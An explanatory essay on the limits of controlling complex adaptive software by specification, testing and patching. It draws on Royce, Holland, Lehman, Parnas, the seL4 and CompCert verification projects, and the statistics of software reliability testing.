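# How far complex adaptive software systems can be controlled by specification, testing and patching

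## What is the usual way of controlling software, and when is a system complex and adaptive?

Software engineering is the work of building, running and maintaining computer programs. People usually control a program through a cycle in which they write a specification of what it must and must not do, write the program, test it against the specification, adjust it until it runs well enough, and repair the faults that turn up in use. A patch is a repair to software already in use that fixes a fault or closes a security hole.

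The cycle of specification, testing and patching works well for a great many programs. It is less clear how well it works when the parts of a system react to one another and change as they do so, as happens in large cloud services, in AI models that learn from data, and in systems made up of people, firms and programs. Researchers who study economies, ecosystems and immune systems call systems of roughly this sort complex adaptive systems. Whether the cycle can control them depends on the assumptions behind it.

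### The cycle on a small program

Suppose an online shop needs a program to work out delivery charges. The specification has two lines: an order below £50 pays £4, and an order of £50 or more pays nothing. A programmer writes the code, and a tester tries orders of £49.99, £50.00 and £50.01. The program charges £4 for delivery on the £50.00 order, because the programmer wrote "more than 50" where the specification has "50 or more". The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on accepted software practice, would class this as a defect, an observable difference between what people intend the software to do and what it does. Adding one character fixes it. The programmer may then tune the code, which means making correct code run faster, usually by changing a few lines. A month after release, a customer with a £52 order and a £5 voucher complains about paying for delivery.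 The specification does not cover vouchers, so the shop decides whether they count towards the £50 threshold, adds a third line and issues a patch.

Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* sets out the same cycle for large programs: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operation. Royce drew on nine years of work, mostly on spacecraft software. He wanted rework to stay between neighbouring steps, so that changes were manageable and the team always had a settled baseline to return to. Teams now repeat the cycle far more often, and according to the IEEE Computer Society, engineers may keep refining requirements for as long as the software is in service.

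The cycle depends on four assumptions, and the delivery program meets them all. First, people can write down the behaviour they want, and here two lines are almost enough. Second, they can check the parts separately, as in unit testing, where a developer tests one module in isolation. Third, test conditions resemble real use. A £50 order in the test is the same as a £50 order from a customer, and for larger systems the IEEE Computer Society tells engineers to keep their test environments matched to the live one. Fourth, a repair has only local effects. The added character changes the charge for orders of exactly £50 and nothing else.

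Royce already had doubts about local repair. He found that a minor code change corrected an analyst's mistake in, say, orbital mechanics without disturbing anything else. But a team could only analyse timing and storage beforehand, and first experienced them in testing, at the end of the project. If the program then ran too slowly or needed too much memory, no small patch would help. The redesign could break the requirements on which the design rested, and Royce warned of overruns of up to 100 percent. Timing is harder to correct than an orbit calculation because it depends on the whole program as it runs. Royce still thought the approach sound, and his remedies (design early, document heavily, build a pilot version first) were ways of meeting such problems sooner. His programs were not adaptive, so the limit he found comes from interaction alone.

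### Complicated systems and complex ones

A large system can still be controlled by specification, testing and patching. Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Frontiers of Engineering*, distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system may have a vast number of parts, but each keeps the role its designer gave it, and engineers can understand the whole by understanding the parts and how they fit together. In a complex system, the behaviour of the whole depends on interactions that a list of parts does not capture. Large computers can be complicated and still under control. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, report that decades of work on fault tolerance gave IBM's zSeries servers a mean time to failure of several decades. Systems become hard to control when their parts depend heavily on one another, and Bar-Yam (2005), in *About engineering complex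 systems*, identifies this interdependence as the fundamental limit of engineering by decomposition.

The standard account of complex adaptive systems comes from the computer scientist John Holland. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines them as systems with large numbers of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. These systems share four features. The agents act in parallel, sending signals to one another. They follow if-then rules, so their actions depend on which signals are present. They combine groups of rules into reusable blocks, which lets them respond to a new situation without a special rule for it. And they change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance.

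That last feature is harder than it sounds, because an agent has to work out which of its earlier acts contributed to a later success, even though rewards come late and irregularly. A chess player, for example, learns who won but gets little indication of which much earlier move made the difference. The agent also has to replace bad rules with plausible new ones, and Holland compares random replacements to inserting instructions at random into a computer program. Because the agents keep revising their rules, such systems rarely settle. Holland concludes that one cannot understand them by studying the parts and adding up their behaviour, and must study the interactions as well. Testing a single part still tells an engineer something about that part, but it no longer gives assurance that the whole system will work.

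There is no agreed definition of a complex adaptive system. *A Case for Sandia Investment in Complex Adaptive Systems Science and Technology* (Johnson, Backus and colleagues, 2011) acknowledges this, then defines one as a system whose structure modifies to enable success in its environment. A thermostat does not meet this definition, since it responds to the room without altering its own structure. Neither does a set of oddly coupled oscillators, however unpredictable. Holland's definition is based on many interacting agents, while this one could include a single program that rewires itself. For the control of software, it makes sense to keep Holland's emphasis on interaction, leave the size open, and define a complex adaptive system as one with many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Johnson and colleagues also insist that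 systems do not become adaptive at a particular scale, but lie on a continuum with real differences between its distant points.

Whether a system counts as complex and adaptive depends as much on where its boundary is drawn as on the wording of the definition. In *Towards a Definition of Complex Software System*, Žižka, Rossi and Pitner (2023) list thirteen properties, seven of them necessary. One of the necessary properties is that the strength of the interactions changes over time. The Internet meets this condition if its developers, companies and communities count as parts of it, because they keep connecting services in new ways. If they are left out, it may not. Žižka, Rossi and Pitner accept that there may be no complex software system whose boundary excludes all humans. The same software may therefore be merely complicated to an engineer who considers only the code, but part of a complex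 adaptive system to the person responsible for the whole service.

### Feedback and emergence

Interactions become hard to follow when they form a feedback loop, in which a change has effects that strengthen or weaken that same change. A thermostat weakens a rise in room temperature by switching the heating off. A shop's bestseller list strengthens a rise in sales, because listed products sell more and so move higher up the list. The list can make one lucky product dominate even if the program that compiles it has no defects.

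Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and belongs to no single part. Ottino, in *Engineering complex systems*, uses highways to illustrate systems that are more than the sum of their parts, and remarks that emergent properties are far from engineers' traditional concern with design and purpose. Philosophers have argued over how mysterious emergence is, and Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines a version that is not mysterious. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from external conditions and the rule that governs how the states of the system's small-scale parts change over time, but only by simulating those changes step by step.

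Bedau's first example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before; a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Under this rule, a pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Conway proved that Life patterns can form a universal computer. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt, so none can determine for every Life pattern whether it will stabilise.

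Such systems still have regularities, even though individual cases are hard to derive. Bedau points out that anyone who runs many random Life grids can measure how often a small travelling pattern called a glider appears within the first hundred steps, and can state the result as a reliable probability. Deriving a single case also requires the complete stream of external conditions as input. Someone running Life has this because the starting grid is the only input, but someone running a public website does not know what next week's visitors will do.

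A stronger view of emergence holds that some wholes influence their parts in ways that cannot be traced to the parts. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic", and found that its defenders kept citing the same papers, most of them about twenty-five years old, as evidence of its scientific use. This view is not needed to explain software, because every state of a program follows from its code, its data and its inputs. Weak emergence is still a problem, because a company can own every line of code and still have to run the system to learn what it does.

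The Game of Life is emergent but not adaptive, because its cells follow one fixed rule. Bedau's second example, a simulation that Norman Packard designed, is also adaptive. Its agents search for resources, reproduce and pass on genes for their behaviour. In one version, each agent also carries a gene for its own mutation rate. Nobody set a target for that rate, but selection lowered it to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled the behaviour genes of every living agent. The population became much worse at gathering resources, and the mutation rate rose even though the experimenters had not changed it directly. Both eventually returned to their earlier levels.

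### Four kinds of adaptation

Both people and machines adapt software, and the different kinds of adaptation are not equally difficult to control by specification, testing and patching.

Developers adapt a system whenever they change its code. While the system is small, they can plan each change with the whole system in mind. Johnson and colleagues describe how a system that outgrows any one engineer's understanding becomes a patchwork of old and replacement components, maintained by many engineers who each make short-sighted local repairs. It becomes less safe to assume that a repair has only local effects, because the engineer making it can no longer see how far they reach. Good structure makes this assumption much safer. Johnson and colleagues note that a change to one module does no harm elsewhere as long as its effects stay largely inside the module and it follows the rules for how modules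 interact.

Some software changes its own configuration while it runs. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a research survey, defines it as software that adjusts itself to meet its users' goals under uncertainties that are hard or impossible to deal with before it runs. The usual design puts a managing program around a managed one. The manager monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. Suppose the shop's program asks a courier's computer for prices. The manager monitors how long each answer takes and analyses whether the delay breaks a limit. If it does, the manager plans a switch to another courier and executes it. It also uses the record of past delays to make its next decision. *When Web Apps Heal Themselves* (2026) reports that the average recovery time of a web application built on this pattern fell by 18.6 percent after five rounds of repair.

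The doubtful assumption here is that test conditions resemble use. Kephart and Chess thought it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems with the size and complexity of real ones, and suggested trying new components in the live system alongside older, trusted ones. Žižka and colleagues count self-adaptive software as a subset of complex adaptive software. That label seems too broad for one manager watching one program, but it fits better when many such managers interact. Each then adapts to an environment made up largely of the others. Kephart and Chess warn that there is no guarantee the managers will settle, even when outside conditions are constant, and cite instability among competing pricing programs.

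The shop could also discard its rules and train a model on past deliveries to predict what each order will cost to send. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data rather than from written rules. Examples now largely replace the specification, so the assumption that people can write down the wanted behaviour no longer holds. Checking parts separately also becomes harder, because no single number in the model may correspond to a condition such as "50 or more". Žižka and colleagues take neural networks as an example of order forming out of initially random values. However, a model stops adapting if its makers train it once and then freeze it, but continues to adapt if they retrain it every night on new sales.

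Users and firms adapt as well. Customers learn that delivery is free from £50, add a £6 pair of socks to a £45 order, and send the socks back. The program meets its specification, but the shop loses money. Johnson and colleagues mention users who decline to install patches, or who use technology for purposes and in places its designers never expected. Such adaptation again makes tests less like real use, this time because the software itself has changed how its users behave. A test on customers who have never encountered the £50 threshold will therefore mislead. If the shop patches the program to charge for delivery after a return, customers will adapt to that too, so the patch becomes part of a feedback loop.

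### Control as a matter of degree

Control is a matter of degree. In the delivery program it is strict, since engineers fix every action and could say beforehand what any order will pay. Under looser control, they fix the goal and leave the means open, as in the policies Kephart and Chess wanted administrators to give systems. Kephart and Chess expected connections between components to loosen in the same way. A connection would first specify a physical address, then a name, and eventually only a function, and the system would find a component to perform it when needed. They also expected people to hand over decisions in stages, letting software first gather information, then advise, and only later act.

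An even looser form of control only keeps a system within safe bounds. The shop might let a trained model set delivery charges, but block any charge below zero or above £15 and restore the previous version of the software (a rollback) if the model keeps setting charges outside that range. Engineers often pair rollback with a staged rollout, in which they release a change to a small part of the system first and widen it if no harm appears. They can use both techniques without predicting everything a change will do, but someone, or some program, must notice the harm in time, and the earlier state must still be available to restore.

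Complex adaptive systems seem to allow a different kind of partial control. According to Holland, all carefully studied examples have lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system. There is no theory for finding these points. This kind of control is much weaker than controllability in the formal engineering sense, which means that the available inputs can bring a system from any starting state to any chosen state.

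Specifying only goals or bounds also makes a mistake in them more serious, because everything the system does on its own depends on them. When engineers specify every action, a mistake in one line usually affects only one kind of case. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but to magnify the consequences of any errors people still made in stating the goals. They thought such errors would be very difficult to trace, because a policy affects a system's behaviour only indirectly.

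## How much of the wanted behaviour can be written down in advance?

How completely people can state what a program should do depends more on its purpose than on its size. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, sorted programs into three types by purpose. A formal specification defines an S-program completely, and the programmer only has to satisfy it. Schwab (2024), in *Applying “Laws” of Software Evolution*, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A P-program tackles a problem that people can state precisely but solve only approximately. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) uses chess as an example. The rules fit on a page, but no computer can search every possible game, so the program relies on rough judgements of positions, and its users care how well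 it plays. An E-program mechanises a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models.

The online shop's delivery program is an E-program, even though its specification began with only two lines. Godfrey and German (2013), in *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*, give two reasons why nobody can fully specify such a program. People cannot anticipate everything in the world where it will run, and the program changes that world as soon as they start using it. More careful analysis might have caught the missing rule about vouchers, but it probably would not have predicted the returned socks, because they were a response to the threshold.

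Specification can still be useful for E-programs. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary on Lehman's paper of the same title, highlights his claim that engineers can always divide an E-program into modules until each one is an S-program. The module that computes a charge from an order total has an exact specification, at least for now. But even a correct proof that the whole program meets its specification may be useless if the specification no longer describes what people need.

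### Continuing change and increasing complexity

Lehman (1979), in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle*, stated five laws of program evolution, two of which matter most here. The law of continuing change is that a program in use that reflects some reality outside itself keeps changing or becomes less and less useful. The law of increasing complexity is that a changing program grows more complex unless someone works to prevent it. The second law has mostly economic causes. People ask for features by a certain date at a certain cost, and rarely ask for good structure, which brings no visible benefit. Programmers add changes to the existing code, one on top of another, whereas manufacturers usually put them into a new design.

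Lehman based the laws on about eight programs, and later researchers have tested them on far more data. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011), Neamtiu, Xie and Chen examined 705 releases of nine open-source programs. The law of continuing change held for all nine, but this is limited support because the test only checked that the number of changes was above zero, in programs selected for being actively maintained. The test could not show whether a program left alone becomes less useful, which is the more important half of the law.

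Whether complexity increased depended on how Neamtiu and colleagues measured it. Total cyclomatic complexity, roughly a count of the points where a program can branch, rose in all nine programs, but the programs also grew. The share of possible links between modules that actually existed through shared variables fell in eight of the nine. None of the three defect measures supported another of Lehman's laws, that quality declines.

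In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson studied 810 versions of Linux released between 1994 and 2008. The average complexity of a function fell, mainly because developers added many small ones. This average hid a rise in the number of functions scoring 50 or more, which one standard scale labels "untestable", from 15 to about 400. One function reached almost 600 before developers replaced its long list of cases with a table, which cut the score to 6. That is evidence for the law's exception for work done to reduce complexity, but the exception also makes the law hard to refute, because rising complexity confirms it and falling complexity can be attributed to someone's effort.

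A software project can stabilize without its program becoming simpler. *Stabilization Without Simplification* (2026) models a project in which the burden of making changes keeps rising while becoming less variable. This is a theoretical result about what can happen, but it is a reason not to take a predictable maintenance schedule as a sign that the code has become easier to understand.

### Parnas and missile defence

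The most famous argument that a particular system could not be specified concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US programme begun after President Reagan called in 1983 for a defence against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained that he had resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing because nobody could have good reason to trust the software. He did not object to weapons development in general, and had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years.

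Part of the argument applies to all software. In most older branches of engineering, products behave according to continuous functions, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer a good deal about the loads in between. Software has a vast number of separate states, and a change of one penny in an order can send the program down a different path. Computer hardware also has many states, but engineers build much of it from copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively, and programs seldom have such a repetitive structure.

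The rest of the argument is about missile defence. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without its designers knowing the characteristics of either, and an enemy could change both on the day of the attack. It would run on whatever computers and communication links survived. It would have to meet strict deadlines, although its designers could not work out the heaviest load in advance. Its weapons and sensors would contain large programs of their own, which other teams would modify independently.

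Testing and patching could not make up for a poor specification of missile defence software either. Parnas described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable through such repairs, but that a missile war would be too short for them and no realistic test could precede it. His team had also tried to write complete requirements for a Navy real-time program it was rebuilding. It could write precise documents, but found the decisions that went into them hard to make without having built a similar system before, and nobody had built a similar missile defence.

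Parnas doubted that anyone could prove so large a program correct. He added that even with such a proof he would not know what it meant, because nobody could show that a program satisfying the specification would do what people expected of it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but it does not answer Parnas's second objection, which is the main one.

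Another reply was to change the design. In a public debate with Parnas in 1985, Charles Seitz favoured dividing the defence into loosely connected groups that could fight on their own (Bowyer, 2002). Engineers could then test one group and infer something about many, though the inference would fail if the groups interfered with one another. The division would reduce the problems of size and lost communications, but not the problem of unknown decoys. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, also thought that reliable software for missile defence might be impossible.

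Parnas's argument depends on four conditions all being true: the opponent is unknown, the software cannot be tested realistically, it cannot be repaired, and it must not fail. Very little software meets all four. A payroll system or a search engine can start with an incomplete specification and improve in use. Parnas gave this as the reason so much imperfect software is good enough to use.

### What a proof covers

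Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, usually with a computer checking every step. The proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines. Larger programs have since been verified, the best known being the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart.

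The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with a proof script of about 200,000 lines, or roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code. The proof establishes that the C code always follows the kernel's abstract specification, which is much stronger than showing that it avoids certain kinds of crash.

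The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and the group expected that repeating it would take under ten. A post from the project, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the cost below $400 per line, excluding one-off investment in tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, cost between a half and a third as much. That is a reasonable price for a few thousand lines on which everything else depends, but it does not suggest that the same methods could have proved a million lines of changing business software correct.

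The original proof, described in *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that users therefore no longer have to trust the compiler or linker, but that faults may remain in the assembly and boot code and in the code that manages parts of the memory hardware. Even a perfect kernel will enforce a badly chosen policy. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns users that "verified" does not mean "zero bugs", and that a system built on a verified kernel still needs a sound design and correct initialisation.

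When developers change verified code, they have to update the proof to match, so continuing change adds verification work as well as programming work. In *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe their experience of maintaining the verified code as it evolved.

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Its proof shows that the translated program behaves as the C program's formal meaning allows. Xavier Leroy's 2009 paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that the work took about 42,000 lines in the proof system Coq and three person-years. A compiler suits this treatment unusually well because its specification relates two languages that people can define mathematically before they write the compiler.

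A test of C compilers gives some idea of how useful such a proof is. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

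CompCert did far better than the other compilers, but the team still found wrong-code errors in a part that the proof did not cover. The formal model of one processor also left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that did not fit. The team found no errors in the part that optimises programs, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that proof removes faults from the code it covers, though the missing limit shows that faults can remain in the formal description of the machine the code runs on.

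A distributed system, in which several computers cooperate over a network, has more surroundings for a specification to describe. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Since they had found no bugs in the proved protocols, the team built a testing kit aimed at the boundaries of the verified code. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

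### The limits that mathematics sets

Some limits on verification do not depend on cost or skill. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, such as returning zero for every input. This holds for any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what the program computes rather than how its code is written.

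The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which also rules out a general test for whether patterns in the Game of Life stabilise. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program has the property. Take a program G that has it, and assume that a program that never halts lacks it (if not, use the opposite property). To find out whether a program M halts on an input x, build a new program that first runs M on x and, if M halts, then behaves exactly like G. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on x, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

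The theorem rules out any single method that answers correctly for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as the seL4 group did. A checker may also answer "don't know", or reject some good programs so as never to accept a bad one. Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to check. The question is decidable in principle for a program with a fixed, finite memory, because it has a finite number of states, though 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

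Similar limits apply to software that assembles itself. Wareham and de Haan studied systems that choose components from a library to satisfy a list of requirements, then adapt that choice while running (*Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*, 2022). If the structure of the components is unrestricted, no algorithm can always find a correct system or always adapt one correctly. Under standard assumptions, the problem is still intractable for many restricted classes, even when each candidate is quick to check. Some combinations of restrictions do make it tractable. Researchers have also built a working web server that assembles itself from a library of 30 components. Engineers who want guarantees from adaptive software may therefore have to limit how it can adapt.

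### Correct parts that conflict

If engineers can divide an E-program into modules with exact specifications, it is tempting to verify the modules and treat the whole as correct. Telephone engineers learned that this can fail. Call waiting plays a tone to a customer who is already on the phone when a second call arrives. Call forwarding on busy sends that second call to another number. Each feature has a clear specification, and a programmer can implement each one perfectly. Written side by side, the two rules are:

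- if a line is busy and a call arrives, keep the call and play a tone;
- if a line is busy and a call arrives, send the call elsewhere.

A customer who buys both features cannot have both applied to the same call, because the call cannot both wait and be forwarded. A tool that checks the two rules together can detect this contradiction, and engineers can resolve it by giving one feature priority. They have to decide which one, because neither specification sets the priority.

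Features can also conflict without their specifications contradicting each other. Suppose Alice blocks all calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Alice dials Bob and reaches Carol. Both features worked as specified, because the block only checks the number Alice dials. A consistency checker can detect the conflict only if somebody has specified that the block also covers where a call ends up. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to consider, in addition to groups of three. Components that adjust continuously can also destabilise one another even when each meets its specification.

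### When proof becomes cheap

For most of this history, people could blame the rarity of verified software on the labour of proof. AI models are reducing that labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools search for much of the proof automatically, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the argument. On an earlier test of Dafny proofs, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. The programs in these tests were far smaller than an operating system, but at that rate of improvement, the labour that went into seL4 is a poor guide to how much proof will take in future.

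A machine-checked proof also removes much of the need to trust a model's work, because the checker accepts only valid steps, whether a person or a model found them. The main remaining weakness is that the statement being proved may leave out something people want. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a model could supply a valid proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Sorting is an S-program, and people know what they want from it, but a similar omission in the specification of a hospital's booking system may be much harder to notice.

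Parnas anticipated part of this in 1985, when enthusiasts hoped that computers would write the missile-defence software from specifications. He replied that automatic programming was no help to people who lacked the information to write a specification they could trust. Models can help people write specifications by proposing missing conditions or producing odd cases. If proofs took little effort, developers could also redo them after every change, which would remove one of the best reasons for leaving E-programs unverified. But people still have to judge the odd cases and check the assumptions about networks, hardware and users against real conditions.

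Even a single goal can be hard to state. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, imagine an employer replacing a cleaner with a robot. The specification could list actions such as sweeping, kinds of dirt to remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. It would also have to cover moving small objects, unplugging devices and the risk of breaking something. Harel and colleagues propose shared, extensible vocabularies of objects, actions and relations, so that developers don't each have to start from nothing. Such a vocabulary would make it easier to state that the robot must not unplug medical equipment, but the employer would still have to decide whether it should unplug a stranger's laptop to clean behind the desk. Some AI companies describe the behaviour they want from their models in written constitutions.

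## What can testing establish about a system before and during use?

If a program accepts only a finite set of inputs, trying all of them proves that it handles them correctly. This is an exception to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra discussed exceptions in the same essay. The delivery program could be tested on every input if no order exceeds £1,000, because there are then about 100,000 possible totals in pence, and a computer can try them all in under a second. Vouchers of up to £50 raise the number of combinations to about 500 million. If the charge also depends on the customer's past orders and returns, nobody can try every history. Testers of most software therefore try a sample, and statistics determines how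 much they can infer from it.

### What a run without failures shows

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). When testers see no failure in t hours, the 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about three failures per 1,000 hours.

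The 95 percent means that a program worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that the program has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

This is practical for modest targets. Salako and Zhao give the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where the software-based part of the protection system had a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The same arithmetic applies to demands instead of hours, so about 3,000 demands without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the software met the target, and about 4,600 would give 99 percent.

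Civil aviation is much more demanding, commonly requiring fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this requirement, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

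Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers can run copies in parallel and add up their hours, but even with 10,000 copies the average wait for one failure would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

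Cheap computing has weakened that last point. A million simulated copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But each copy has to meet its own fair sample of situations, because a million copies replaying one flight provide evidence about only that flight. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They thought the main doubts now concerned the software that runs the tests and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

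Testers can also save time on some systems by supplying inputs faster than they arrive in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for their extreme target. A flight-control program already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so this approach would save little time.

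Repairing the faults found in testing can make a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear early, leaving rare ones behind. In Edward Adams's data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

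### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know who wrote a program, how similar programs have performed and perhaps which parts have been proved correct. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with test results. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has almost no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the program's chance of running another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half.

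They then asked how much prior belief an observer would need to make up for a short test. In their example, the observer wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the test lasts only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given the program a 46 percent chance before the test began. Almost all the observer's confidence therefore comes from prior belief rather than from the test.

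A belief that strong is difficult to justify. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and we had no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the chance that the next will succeed is 11/12. That record is useful for choosing a supplier, but it leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next system misses its target. The same difficulty affects self-driving cars. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) restates the conclusion that high confidence in safety has to come partly from sources other than observed safe operation.

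Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But their independence is doubtful. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who gave 27 versions of one program a million test inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Testing whether very reliable versions fail independently takes about as long as testing the whole system, because testers have to wait for shared failures. Voting may still make a system safer, but engineers cannot calculate how safe it is by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

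Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence more cautiously. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the program fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The method then finds the least favourable result that any detailed belief consistent with that statement could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation in this way. The method protects against overconfidence in the prior belief, but it still needs test data that represent the system's use.

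### When the tests no longer resemble use

The 3/t bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the online shop tries 10,000 realistic orders without a failure, which gives an upper bound of three failures per 10,000 orders. The program fails whenever a customer combines a voucher with an earlier return, but only one order in a million does this at the time of the test. Customers then discover that the combination saves money, and soon one order in 100 uses it. The failure rate is now 100 in 10,000, far above the bound, although nobody has changed the code.

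Adaptation inside the software causes a different problem. If the shop retrains a model every night, each morning's version is a new program. Suppose 1,000 machines run it all day without a failure. That gives 24,000 machine-hours of evidence and an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 8,000 machine-hours, but the shop then replaces the model. The old record is still partial evidence about the new version if the shop can show that the new version is no worse, and researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to such arguments. Otherwise, the count of failure-free hours restarts every day.

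Tests can also be too much alike. Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who is fairly sure that the tests are independent but allows a 5 percent chance that successes cluster together. Failure-free tests at first raise this assessor's conservative confidence, but as they accumulate they lower it, eventually towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a sign that the tests are easy. In the extreme case, the first test's result determines all the others, so a million tests provide only as much information as one.

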